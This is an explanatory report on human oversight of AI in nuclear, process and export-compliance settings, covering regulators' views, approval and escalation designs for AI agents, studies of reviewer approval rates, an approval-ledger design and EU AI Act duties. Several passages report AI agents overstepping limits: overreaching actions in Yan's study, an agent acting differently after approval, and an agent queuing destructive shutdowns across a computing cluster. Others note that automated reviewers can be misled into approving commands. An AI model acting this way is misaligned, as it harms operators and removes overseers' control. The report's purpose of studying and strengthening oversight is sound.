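Nuclear and process safety regulators have mostly concluded that their existing rules can accommodate AI. Those rules often specify the required result and let the company choose the method, so they do not need rewriting for each technology. The company still has the harder task of proving that the AI is safe enough.

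Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) worked through two possible uses of AI with companies and other regulators. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which is not a formal regulatory position, summarises research it commissioned. Researchers had not found a suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but the research concluded that many nuclear applications are possible if AI works alongside other technology. ONR adds that it is beginning to see signs that suitable system designs could make some applications demonstrably safe.

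In one proposal, AI would sort X-ray images of welds into clear images and those with unacceptable defects. A radiographer would review the images flagged as defective and only a sample of the clear ones. The target is to detect 90 percent of the defects that need action, with 95 percent confidence, which is the current industry standard. A reviewer who concentrates on the flagged images will see few of the defects the AI misses, as with sanctions alerts that a model clears. ONR therefore expects companies to plan for missed defects by other means.

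The other proposal includes sorting nuclear waste. AI would pick out particular items by sight, and a separate gamma detector would check their radioactivity. The visual system currently detects about 80 percent of the items, whereas the existing manual process puts none in the wrong category. The detector is a good independent check on the items the AI picks out. The effect of missing an item depends on where it goes by default, so the safest design would leave it with the more hazardous waste.

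ONR recommends strict controls at first, which a company can relax as it gathers evidence. Suppliers may take on some of the work, but the company that runs the site remains legally accountable. In its announcement of the findings, ONR (2026) said that the British framework is well suited to AI and that safety depends on how a company designs and uses each application.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reached a similar view after examining its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the framework generally sufficient but in need of clarification in places. NRC slides identify 71 guides with potential gaps and include a recommendation for guidance on fail-safe design in safety systems. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the largest group of gaps concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides assume that people do the work. If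 AI tests a safety system instead, an error could cause a faulty trip to be recorded as working and left in service.

Havtil is more cautious than either nuclear regulator. It considers knowledge about AI in safety-related systems weak and tells companies to apply the precautionary principle. People must be able to monitor and control such systems safely at all times, which requires enough competent staff. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* reports worrying examples from the petroleum industry, especially where AI specialists developed a system without knowing enough about major accidents.

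HSE also applies existing law, which requires a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work. For 2026/27, it plans new guidance and a study of cognitive offloading (leaving one's thinking to a machine) in major hazard industries. The results could change the 10 percent operator failure rate used in the calculation. If reliance on AI raised that rate to 30 percent, accidents would roughly triple, from 0.0001 to 0.0003 a year with the operator as an independent safeguard, and from 0.011 to 0.031 with the operator approving each trip.

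## Approval steps for AI agents that can act

An automatic trip can do only one thing, such as close a valve. An AI agent with access to a company's order system or plant controls can choose among many actions, some of them irreversible. The company decides how much of that freedom the agent gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that even a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

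### Approval before, review after, and escalation

Suppose an agent handles 200 export orders a day. It updates customer records, prepares documents and can release goods from the warehouse. The company can involve people in three ways.

| Arrangement | Delay | Workload | Typical missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action first | Every action waits, all weekend if nobody is on duty | Grows with the number of actions | The reviewer approves a wrong action because the agent proposed it |
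| A person reviews actions afterwards | None | The company chooses how much to check | A wrong action takes effect and continues until someone finds it |
| The agent acts alone unless a set condition sends the case to a person | Only escalated cases wait | Depends on the conditions | A wrong action meets none of the conditions, so nobody looks at it |

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works when staff can correct a mistake, such as a wrong phone number for a customer, but not when a shipment of pumps has already left the country. It also tends to miss rare mistakes if people check only a random sample, for example of the sanctions alerts a model has cleared. When approval is required beforehand, reviewers see only what the agent proposes, so they can miss steps it fails to suggest, such as rescreening an old customer.

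Escalation works only if the right actions trigger it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. Sending everything else to a person is a sensible default because it covers cases nobody foresaw.

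An agent can also escalate when its own confidence is low, which Microsoft's Agent Framework supports, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Low confidence is a weak condition on its own. ChatGPT-4o, for example, was highly confident even about research projects that an export expert had marked as ambiguous. A fixed condition, such as a new end user, triggers escalation even when the agent's confidence is high.

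In a long task, the company also has to decide when to check the agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes in multi-step tasks. Checks at calculated points during the task reduced completion time by 13.54 percent compared with one check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. An early mistake can spoil every later step, for example if an export agent records the wrong end user at the quotation stage. But Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoints to save time, so they may not be the best points to catch an illegal shipment.

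### How often people approve agents' requests

The best data come from software developers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

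A planted error is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The vendor replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

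Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a developer or an export analyst would. Still, the results cast doubt on adding a person as a second check on everything. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

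Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these overreached the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model handled eight actions itself and escalated the other ten, including all seven overreaching actions. People in that group still approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions.

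A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67 percent of them. Some approvals may have reflected what people wanted, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But the second group's result is discouraging for escalation, because the model flagged every action that went too far and people still allowed almost half of them.

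A company can therefore prevent people from overriding some refusals with one click. Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this must leave the automated-review mode or run the command personally. Similarly, an order system could block the release of goods to a listed company unless the record contains a valid licence.

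Developers describe their own reviewing more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed practitioners after interviewing 18 of them. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. (They could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time, while 76.6 percent said they checked requests to write or delete files more closely than other requests.

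Even careful reviewers need approval requests that describe what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. A short command can run a long script that the reviewer never sees. An export reviewer asked to approve "transaction 4471" would have the same problem if the request did not show the goods, the parties and the delivery address.

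None of this research tested compliance staff. They know the rules better than Yan's participants did, but they also see far more requests.

### How many requests one person can examine

Suppose a reviewer spends six hours a day on requests and the rest on meetings, breaks and questions from colleagues. The table shows how many requests one reviewer can handle in that time and how many reviewers the company needs if its agents produce 600 requests a day.

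| Time per request | Requests per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed for 600 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 2,700 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 360 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 120 | 5 |
| 12 minutes | 30 | 20 |

In Yan's study, people who had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions took 142 seconds in total, an average of about eight seconds per action. Three minutes might be enough to compare an order with the customer's record and a screening result. Twelve minutes might allow a quick look at who owns the buyer.

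If one reviewer takes three minutes over each request, the backlog grows by 480 a day. After a five-day week, 2,400 requests are waiting, enough to fill 20 working days. To keep up, the reviewer would have to decide each request in 36 seconds. Managers who see only an empty queue may then conclude that the arrangement is working.

People also avoid approval requests by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, according to Anthropic. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions. Resilient Cyber notes that the share is above 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions' experience. These users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced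 users seem to move from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be reasonable for code they can restore, but once an agent has released a shipment, it is too late to interrupt it.

A better way to reduce requests is to give the agent a restricted workspace where mistakes do little harm. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the workspace. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but a separate AI reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and asked the user three times. At three minutes per request, a person would have needed 36 hours to review all 720, compared with nine minutes for the three that reached the user.

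The AI reviewer failed to deny about 10 percent of invented cases in which the agent overstepped, and Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also does not check what happens inside the workspace. For an exporter, copying the workspace is safer than copying the reviewer. The exporter can let the agent draft documents and collect facts freely while the order system blocks releases.

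Approving a whole plan also reduces the number of requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which users can review and edit the agent's plan before work starts. Users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may be rejecting approaches they dislike, so the higher rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan. An export plan can also go out of date when a new consignee appears, and the agent should then need fresh approval.

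The Singapore regulator IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that these audits can use the rate at which people override the agent. A low rate could mean that the agent is good or that reviewers aren't reading its work, so an auditor needs to plant errors to tell the difference. A company should also limit the agent's output to what its reviewers can examine. If the queue already holds a day's work, the agent can stop preparing releases and the goods can stay in the warehouse.

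### Guarded Commits

An approval achieves little if the agent can do something different afterwards. Suppose a reviewer approves ten pumps for a buyer in Rotterdam, and the agent then changes the delivery address. The log still shows the order as approved. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had approved an action and then watched the agent do something else.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which software checks the approval when the agent acts. Its main example is a coding agent whose changes need review before they enter a project's protected code. In the past, the person who approved a change typically also held the login that carried it out. Now the agent may hold that login while the person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can proceed without the approval. A log entry recording that someone approved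 the change does not show which version they saw, what evidence they had or which rules applied.

Applied to the pump order, their design would work as follows:

1. When the job starts, a program separate from the agent fixes the version of the company's rules that applies. It also fixes which earlier entries in the approval ledger the job may rely on. Software can add entries to this ledger but cannot change old ones.
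2. A validator checks the planned steps. Every route to the release of the goods must include the right kind of human approval.
3. The system collects the evidence that the rules require and saves exactly what it shows the reviewer, who approves, edits or rejects the order.
4. The system adds the decision to the ledger, along with the reviewer's identity, the evidence and a digital fingerprint of the approved order.
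5. An adapter, the only program with the credential to release goods, checks the ledger entry and either carries out the release or blocks it.

The adapter makes four checks. The steps taken must include the required approval, and the decision must fall under the rules fixed at the start. The order must still match its fingerprint, so a changed delivery address would block the release. Finally, any reuse of an old decision or any automatic rule the system applied must have been valid.

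The system can reuse a decision only if the rules are the same, the evidence is the same apart from minor formatting differences, and the original reviewer's authority is still sufficient. Each reuse creates a new ledger entry that points to the original. This is safer than a false-hit list that suppresses a name indefinitely, but it would still repeat a mistake for as long as the evidence stayed the same, which in TD Bank's case was four years.

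Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 invented plans, some with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval or an approval on only some routes. The validator sorted all of them correctly. They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. In all of the roughly 252,000 cases with the finished work in the data, the reconstruction reproduced the recorded fingerprint.

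They then estimated how many human reviews the system could have skipped. For code, reusing decisions saved only 0.9 percent of reviews. Adding a rule to skip changes that affected only documentation raised this to 8.5 percent, and the outcome differed from the human decision in about 0.1 percent of all cases. A similar rule for short, low-risk translations did badly. People had edited about 63 percent of the additional passages it would have published without review, although some of those edits may have been stylistic. The ledger made it easy to identify the rule responsible.

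Nobody has yet tested the design in a working company or compared it with an ordinary approval system. The experiments also did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter, which is a serious gap because many coding tools leave the user's credentials where the agent can access them. The design handles one decision-maker per approval, so a company would have to extend it for the difficult exports that BAFA wants two people to release.

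A valid ledger entry shows that somebody approved this version of the order, but not that they read the evidence or that the evidence was complete. At GlobalFoundries, the listed company's name was in an address field that the screening software ignored. If GlobalFoundries had also left that field out of the evidence, the adapter would have released the wafers.

### An agent that takes an export order from quotation to shipment

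At each step of an order, the company must decide whether the agent may act, only propose an action, or only gather facts. The pump manufacturer could reasonably divide the steps as follows.

| Step | Agent's role | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Acts on price quotes for catalogue products | Approves sending technical drawings, since technology can also need a licence |
| Customer and end user | Gathers facts | Decides whether the facts are sufficient |
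| Classification | Proposes a control-list entry, or reuses an approved one for an unchanged product | Compares the entry's thresholds with the data sheet |
| Screening | Acts to check every party and place holds, and proposes which alerts to clear | Clears or escalates alerts |
| Licence | Proposes whether the order needs one and drafts the application | Decides, and signs where the rules require it |
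| Packing and booking | Acts once the earlier checks are complete | Handles exceptions |
| Release | Proposes, except for repeat orders that meet fixed conditions | Approves the release |
| After shipment | Gathers proof of delivery, and acts to hold later orders if the facts change | Investigates discrepancies |

The agent should only gather facts about the customer, because a missing fact can change the legal answer. For example, certain computing items need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). An agent that cannot find the parent should record it as unknown. The agent should also look beyond the sales channel, which misled the reviewers at Extreme Networks.

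If the classification is still in doubt, the company can ask BIS for an official one. It can also request an advisory opinion on whether a transaction needs a licence and is likely to get one, although a favourable opinion does not oblige BIS to grant the licence. The agent can draft these requests, but a person should check that the product description is complete.

The agent screens the supplier before booking a shipment because Pegasus broke the rules by arranging a shipment before it had screened the supplier. The agent should screen again just before release.

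At 200 orders a day, spending even three minutes on each release would take ten hours. The company could let the agent release repeat orders if the product, parties and address are unchanged, no licence is required and a new screening finds no matches. The order system should check these conditions itself instead of relying on the agent's report. If 170 of the orders qualify, one reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each of the other 30.

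### An agent that recommends plant settings and schedules maintenance

The second agent reads a chemical plant's sensors, recommends temperatures and flow rates, and plans maintenance. It can gather data and compare pumps without approval. It should only propose new settings, not apply them, and the control system should reject any value outside the range engineers have approved. The agent should have no access to the safety instrumented system, so it cannot change a trip limit, apply a bypass or reset the plant after a trip.

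Operators can approve a series of harmless changes that add up to a risky one. If the agent recommends raising a reactor's temperature by one degree every day, each request looks minor, but after 20 approvals the reactor is 20 degrees hotter. Each request should show the total change since engineers last reviewed the settings. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that AI models of a process can drift over time, which could make a recommendation wrong even when every sensor is accurate.

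Much maintenance work is less risky for an agent to handle. The agent can order parts, and it can bring an inspection forward if the inspection does not require a shutdown or a bypass. But someone responsible for process safety should approve any delay to a test of the safety system, even if the agent presents it as a scheduling change. If hidden faults such as stuck valves develop at a steady rate, doubling the time between tests roughly doubles the chance that the trip will fail when needed. In the example, the trip's failure rate would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent, and accidents would rise from 0.001 to 0.002 a year.

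Reviewers who only approve the inspections an agent schedules cannot catch the ones it leaves out. To find those, a simple program can list every piece of equipment that has passed its maximum interval between inspections, whatever the agent recommends.

### Moving to the safe state without approval

Both agents roughly follow the rule that an agent may move to the safe state alone but needs approval to leave it. The export agent, for example, can hold an order but usually needs approval to release it. The rule works well when waiting is harmless and a mistaken hold is easy to undo. The repeat orders are a limited exception, in which people approve the conditions for release in advance instead of approving each release.

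The rule fails if managers assume that holding an order does no harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 9,990 concerned lawful business, and holding all of those orders could cost customers money or break contracts. A broad hold does more damage. Mayer Brown (2026) describes how Anthropic responded to a US export control order in June 2026 that restricted foreign persons' access to certain models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled the models for all users worldwide. People made that decision, but an agent with the power to suspend accounts could do the same in seconds. An agent should hold only the order in question and need approval to suspend a customer or a whole country.

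Delay can also endanger people. Suppose a hospital abroad urgently needs a ventilator part, and the hospital director's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Holding the part protects the exporter from a violation but may put a patient at risk. Urgency does not make an illegal export legal, so the agent should not release the part when a deadline passes. Instead, it should assemble the evidence and call a human reviewer, and one should be on duty at all hours. The same applies to a replacement sensor for another plant's safety system, because holding it could leave that plant running with the sensor bypassed.

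An agent in a plant may be unable to identify which state is safe. If it shuts down everything, including a reactor's coolant, it could cause the accident it was trying to prevent. Software has similar problems. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, but a rule that stopping is always safe would have allowed them.

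Even in export work, an agent that cancels an order and refunds the buyer instead of holding the transaction may commit a violation. If a sanctioned person has an interest in the payment, the company must freeze the money.

People therefore have to define the safe state for each process before the agent starts work. For an export order, that might mean keeping the goods and the money where they are and notifying a reviewer. For a reactor, it might mean running a tested shutdown sequence. The agent can start either one without approval, but it should need approval to stop the process any other way.

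## European law on human oversight and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act also relies on the idea of a safe state, requiring that people overseeing certain AI systems be able to halt them in one. The Act is the EU's general law on AI and has been in force since August 2024. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Its oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems and start in December 2027 at the earliest. They do not cover software that screens a company's own exports.

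### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

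Suppose an AI system monitors the pressure in a city's gas network and closes valves when it detects a leak. The table shows what each of the five abilities listed in Article 14 means for the person overseeing that system.

| The overseer must be able to | On the gas network |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it detects bursts well but often misses slow leaks |
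| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a screen without alarms does not prove the pipes are sound |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80 percent" is the probability of a leak or the remaining pressure |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reopen a valve that it closed by mistake |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch it off without leaving the network unprotected |

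The last ability is the hardest to design for, because stopping the AI system does not stop the flow of gas. If the system provides the leak protection, a button that only switches it off has the same effect as bypassing that protection. A better design would hand over to a conventional automatic shutdown. Article 14 leaves the provider to define the safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It requires the provider to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a valve that closes by itself and then alerts an operator could comply. This flexibility matters because an approval step can make an automatic shutdown far less reliable.

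Spain's AI supervision agency is less flexible. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, and it discourages letting the system act first. Its examples are a doctor who confirms insulin doses and an official who decides on grants to families. Both normally have time to look at the case, but an operator who had to confirm each valve closure would delay the action that protects people from the gas.

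### The clause on automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act describes automation bias as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they found little in the drafting history to explain why.

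The description clearly covers errors of commission. It fits errors of omission less well because a system that misses a leak may produce no output to rely on, unless the absence of an alarm counts as output. The clause does not mention wrongful dismissal.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a preference for human autonomy. When an overseer wrongly rejects the machine's advice, a human has still made the decision. That preference is easier to defend when a machine recommends refusing someone a benefit than when it warns of a leak, as it did at Enbridge, where staff remained fully in charge while they repeatedly dismissed correct alarms.

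The clause could even encourage overseers to reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems to make overseers more doubtful, for instance by displaying a notice that the output may be unreliable. This would help providers show that they had complied, but rejecting a correct output would harm the deployer and the people the decision affects.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

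The Act does require human approval for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces caught on camera with those in a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If a chemical plant could lawfully use such cameras to spot people on a watchlist, at least two people would have to confirm a match before the plant turned the person away.

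The word "separately" makes this requirement stricter than many second reviews. Two people who watch the same screen together, like Skitka's student crews, would probably not satisfy it. But the Act does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, and seeing it could anchor their own.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false identification in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the check where a mistake may do the most harm.

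The check does not apply to sanctions screening by name. It also does not apply when a bank compares a customer's face with their passport photograph, because the list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

### What the deployer must do

The original text of Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

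Article 26 of the AI Act does not define "authority". A US empowered official must be free to refuse to sign without reprisal, but the Act gives overseers no such explicit protection. It also sets no maximum caseload, although "necessary support" could reasonably be read to include enough time to examine each case.

Companies will need evidence that their human oversight arrangement exists. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisation chart is not enough. A company should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next. It should also record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

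The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for mistakes that take years to surface, as TD Bank's did.

Financial institutions satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the EU internal governance rules they already follow, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

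### When the duties start

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into products a year later. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it conforms to the official "harmonised" standards. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. The others, including one on human oversight, are still in development.

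The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. An industrial operator that rarely replaces its software could therefore run an old system for years without having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Which systems the Act covers

A system can be high-risk if its intended use is in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market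 are high-risk.

The table shows where the kinds of system in the earlier examples would probably fall.

| System | Likely status | Oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a company's own customers and exports | Not high-risk | Never, unless the list changes |
| AI that evaluates the performance of compliance reviewers | High-risk, as an employment use | December 2027 |
| AI that detects gas leaks and closes valves | High-risk, as a safety component of infrastructure | December 2027 |
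| AI that only optimises a plant's output | Not high-risk | Never, unless the list changes |
| AI safety component in pressure equipment that needs independent assessment | High-risk, as part of a product | August 2028 |
| AI safety component in machinery | Under machinery law | Depends on the machinery rules |
| Conventional automatic shutdown at a fixed limit | Not an AI system | Never |

None of the eight areas includes export screening. The law enforcement heading covers systems used by authorities or on their behalf, not a company's checks on its own customers. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a system whose intended purpose matches no listed use cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The pump manufacturer would therefore have no duties under Articles 14 and 26 for its screening software, its classification tool or the agent that releases orders. If it used AI to score its reviewers,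 it might have more duties to them under the Act than it has to anyone for the alerts they review.

The list can grow. The Commission has to review it every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission should have published guidelines on these classifications by 2 February 2026. It released drafts on 19 May and extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. It has not published a final version, and its page for the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still lists the drafts as awaiting formal adoption. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

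According to the drafts, adding a person does not remove a system's high-risk status. Arthur Cox summarises the reason as being that human involvement cannot change the system's intended purpose or area of use. The gas-leak system stays high-risk even if an operator must approve every closure, so its provider must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy and documentation.

Splitting a system into several AI agents does not avoid the high-risk classification either, because the drafts treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as one system. Under the general part, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose model may also count as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service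 is not enough if the sales material promotes them.

A deployer can also become a provider. If a gas company takes a general-purpose model that was not high-risk and sets it up to control emergency valves, the company takes on the provider's duties, including the design requirements in Article 14. Many companies that build agents on somebody else's model may not expect this.

### Infrastructure and machinery

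The infrastructure entry covers only safety components for critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the drafts, says that systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not count, nor do those used only for cybersecurity.

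A leak alarm is hard to classify because it alerts an operator but does not control the valves. The fire alarm example suggests that warning people of danger can itself be a safety function, so a gas-leak alarm is probably covered. But the entry does not mention oil, so similar software on an oil pipeline like Enbridge's would apparently fall outside it. Chemical plants are not on the list either, although AI in some of their equipment could be high-risk under product law.

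Machinery law was originally in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so the Act's own requirements would have applied to high-risk AI in machines. The 2026 amendment moved it to Section B, where sector law applies instead. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, quotes the official reason, which is to simplify the rules for machines that contain AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety commission KAN, reports that the requirements for such AI will now be solely in the Machinery Regulation and that the European Commission is to write them.

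Articles 14 and 26 will therefore not apply directly to an AI system that stops a press when it detects a hand. The change spares manufacturers from having to follow two overlapping sets of rules. The operator's power to override or stop the AI will now depend on how much of Article 14 the Commission carries over. The amendment may lead to further exceptions, because it lets the Commission limit the AI Act's application to other Section A products where sector law already has specific rules, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

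### Scores that decide for people

Two other EU laws can apply to compliance software that the AI Act does not cover. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents.

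In 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. Banks receive the scores and decide whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that this can be so even if the bank's employee has real power to decide otherwise.

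They add that SCHUFA's scoring system is probably not an AI system under the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to quite simple software. Suppose a bank closes an account whenever a name-matching program scores the customer above 95, and an employee signs the closure. If the employee almost never disagrees with the program, the score may be the real decision. But the employee might agree because the program is accurate, so a court would also need to know what else the employee examined.

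Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals. A trading company whose goods are held because of a sanctions match cannot rely on it, although its director might if the match had serious personal consequences. The exception for decisions authorised by law may also cover some sanctions checks.

The AI Act concerns what a system enables its overseer to do, whereas the SCHUFA judgment concerns what determined the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make a decision that counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

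### "Meaningful human intervention" at banks

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from July 2027 to banks and certain other businesses, but not to an ordinary manufacturer. Article 76(5) covers customer checks by automated processes or AI. As Huyut summarises it, "meaningful human intervention" is required in decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The customer must also be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

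This may or may not cover an AI system that clears sanctions alerts. When the system clears an alert, the bank keeps the customer, which could count as a decision to continue the relationship. A bank could reply that clearing a false alert leaves the relationship unchanged, so it isn't a decision. If clearing an alert is such a decision, rechecking a 5 percent sample may not be enough, because no person would have looked at the other 95 percent.

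The right to challenge a decision helps people whom the software has wrongly matched with a sanctions list. It doesn't help banks find missed matches, because a listed customer whom the bank has wrongly cleared has no reason to complain. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same limit, so banks still have to find missed matches themselves.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

All these laws rely on people being able to perform the oversight required of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a study of 41 policies, Ben Green (2022) argues that people mostly can't, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore protect people less than they promise, while the promise makes flawed systems look acceptable. When a system fails, its frontline operator can take the blame for a choice that vendors and senior officials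 made.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and approve the decision.

The experiments support much of the first claim. For example, most testers who reviewed a coding agent's requests let a clearly dangerous command through. But how well people do depends on the task. A reviewer with a passport number and enough time can often tell whether a customer is the listed person. Green's objection is stronger when the reviewer sees only the AI system's own summary.

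The point about blame applies less well to sanctions. OFAC made TD Bank and American Express pay, and neither could pass its liability on to the analyst who cleared the alert. Within a company, though, a manager may find it easier to blame a reviewer than to question the decision to buy the software.

The AI Act partly addresses the criticism that human oversight legitimises bad systems. Oversight is only one of several safeguards in the Act, so a provider cannot substitute a human reviewer for an accurate system. The draft guidelines reinforce this by not allowing human involvement to change a system's classification.

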